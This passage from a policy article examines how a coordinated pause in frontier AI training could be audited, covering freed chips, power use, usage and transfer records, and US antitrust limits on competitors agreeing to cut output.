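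Developers outside the pause can read published results too, so the rule that discourages participants from cheating would also give outsiders any useful discoveries. The group allows companies to keep some code secret, such as code that would reveal a model's design. The group assumes in its projection that the safety research would improve capabilities as much as devoting another 5% of the computing directly to them. The participant would then have the equivalent of 100,000 H100e improving its models, compared with 700,000 before the pause.

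### What somebody would have to record

To work out where the capacity went, an auditor needs records of what each cluster was doing, which chips changed hands, and how much power each site used. These records should begin before the pause does, because otherwise a participant could claim a large sacrifice by announcing an enormous run it had never planned.

At 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, the participant's 400,000 freed H100e draw about 440 megawatts at full load. The records would show roughly the following.

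| What happened to the chips | Record of use | Record of transfers | Site power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left on but idle | No jobs | None | Falls by 330 to 350 megawatts |
| Served customers | Requests that match customers' bills | None | Rises and falls over the day |
| Leased to another company | The tenant's jobs | The tenant, dates and number of chips | Depends on the tenant |
| Trained a model in secret | Jobs under a false description | None | High, with rapid swings unless the operator smooths them |

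Operators would find it hard to make power use look lower than it is, so an hourly meter reading can show that most chips are off or idle. Such readings are poor evidence of what busy chips are doing, because operators can smooth out the power swings that would reveal a large training run.

Auditors have to settle that question from the record of use, which companies produce themselves, but they could compare it with other evidence. If the participant says it has more than doubled the computing it uses for customers, the amount it bills them or its number of free users should have grown too. The AI Futures Project thinks that harsh penalties, combined with interviews and whistleblower protection, might be enough within one country, but it would prefer auditors who work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

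Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed in principle to have such evaluators, and Anthropic has begun working with them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. To measure how capacity is redistributed, though, the evaluators would need access to the system that assigns jobs to chips, as well as to the models and safety tests.

Equipment that monitors network traffic could check the record of use without relying on the company's word, but it might expose customers' private data. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems as auditors, because their memory can be erased after the inspection. Under an agreement between countries, inspectors would also have to look for undeclared chips.

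The record of transfers is the easiest to overlook, even though it is the simplest to keep. If the participant returned 200,000 rented H100e to a cloud company, an auditor who didn't ask the company who rented them next would miss half of the freed capacity.

### Whether competitors may agree to this

Competing companies can't freely agree to produce less. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a plain agreement between competitors to limit output without considering its benefits. A joint decision to train fewer models could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support."

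A good motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies would have a better case if they agreed on a safety standard that each could meet in its own way, because courts generally weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition.

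The terms that govern freed chips could cause more legal trouble than the halt. Participants that agreed on who could lease chips from whom, or at what rent, would be dividing up a market in which they all buy or sell. Refusing to lease to outsiders would also be risky, because outsiders are potential competitors. Even if participants only shared records of what they used their computing for, each would learn how much capacity its rivals had for customers. An independent auditor could reduce that risk by collecting the records and reporting only whether each company had complied.

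OpenAI's proposal relies on standards that laboratories agree among themselves and gives governments no specific role, Diario TI reports. This makes it more exposed to competition law than Anthropic's. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants companies to develop standards voluntarily while Congress works on a law that would set the binding limits. If a statute ordered the halt and specified what participants could do with their chips, each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.
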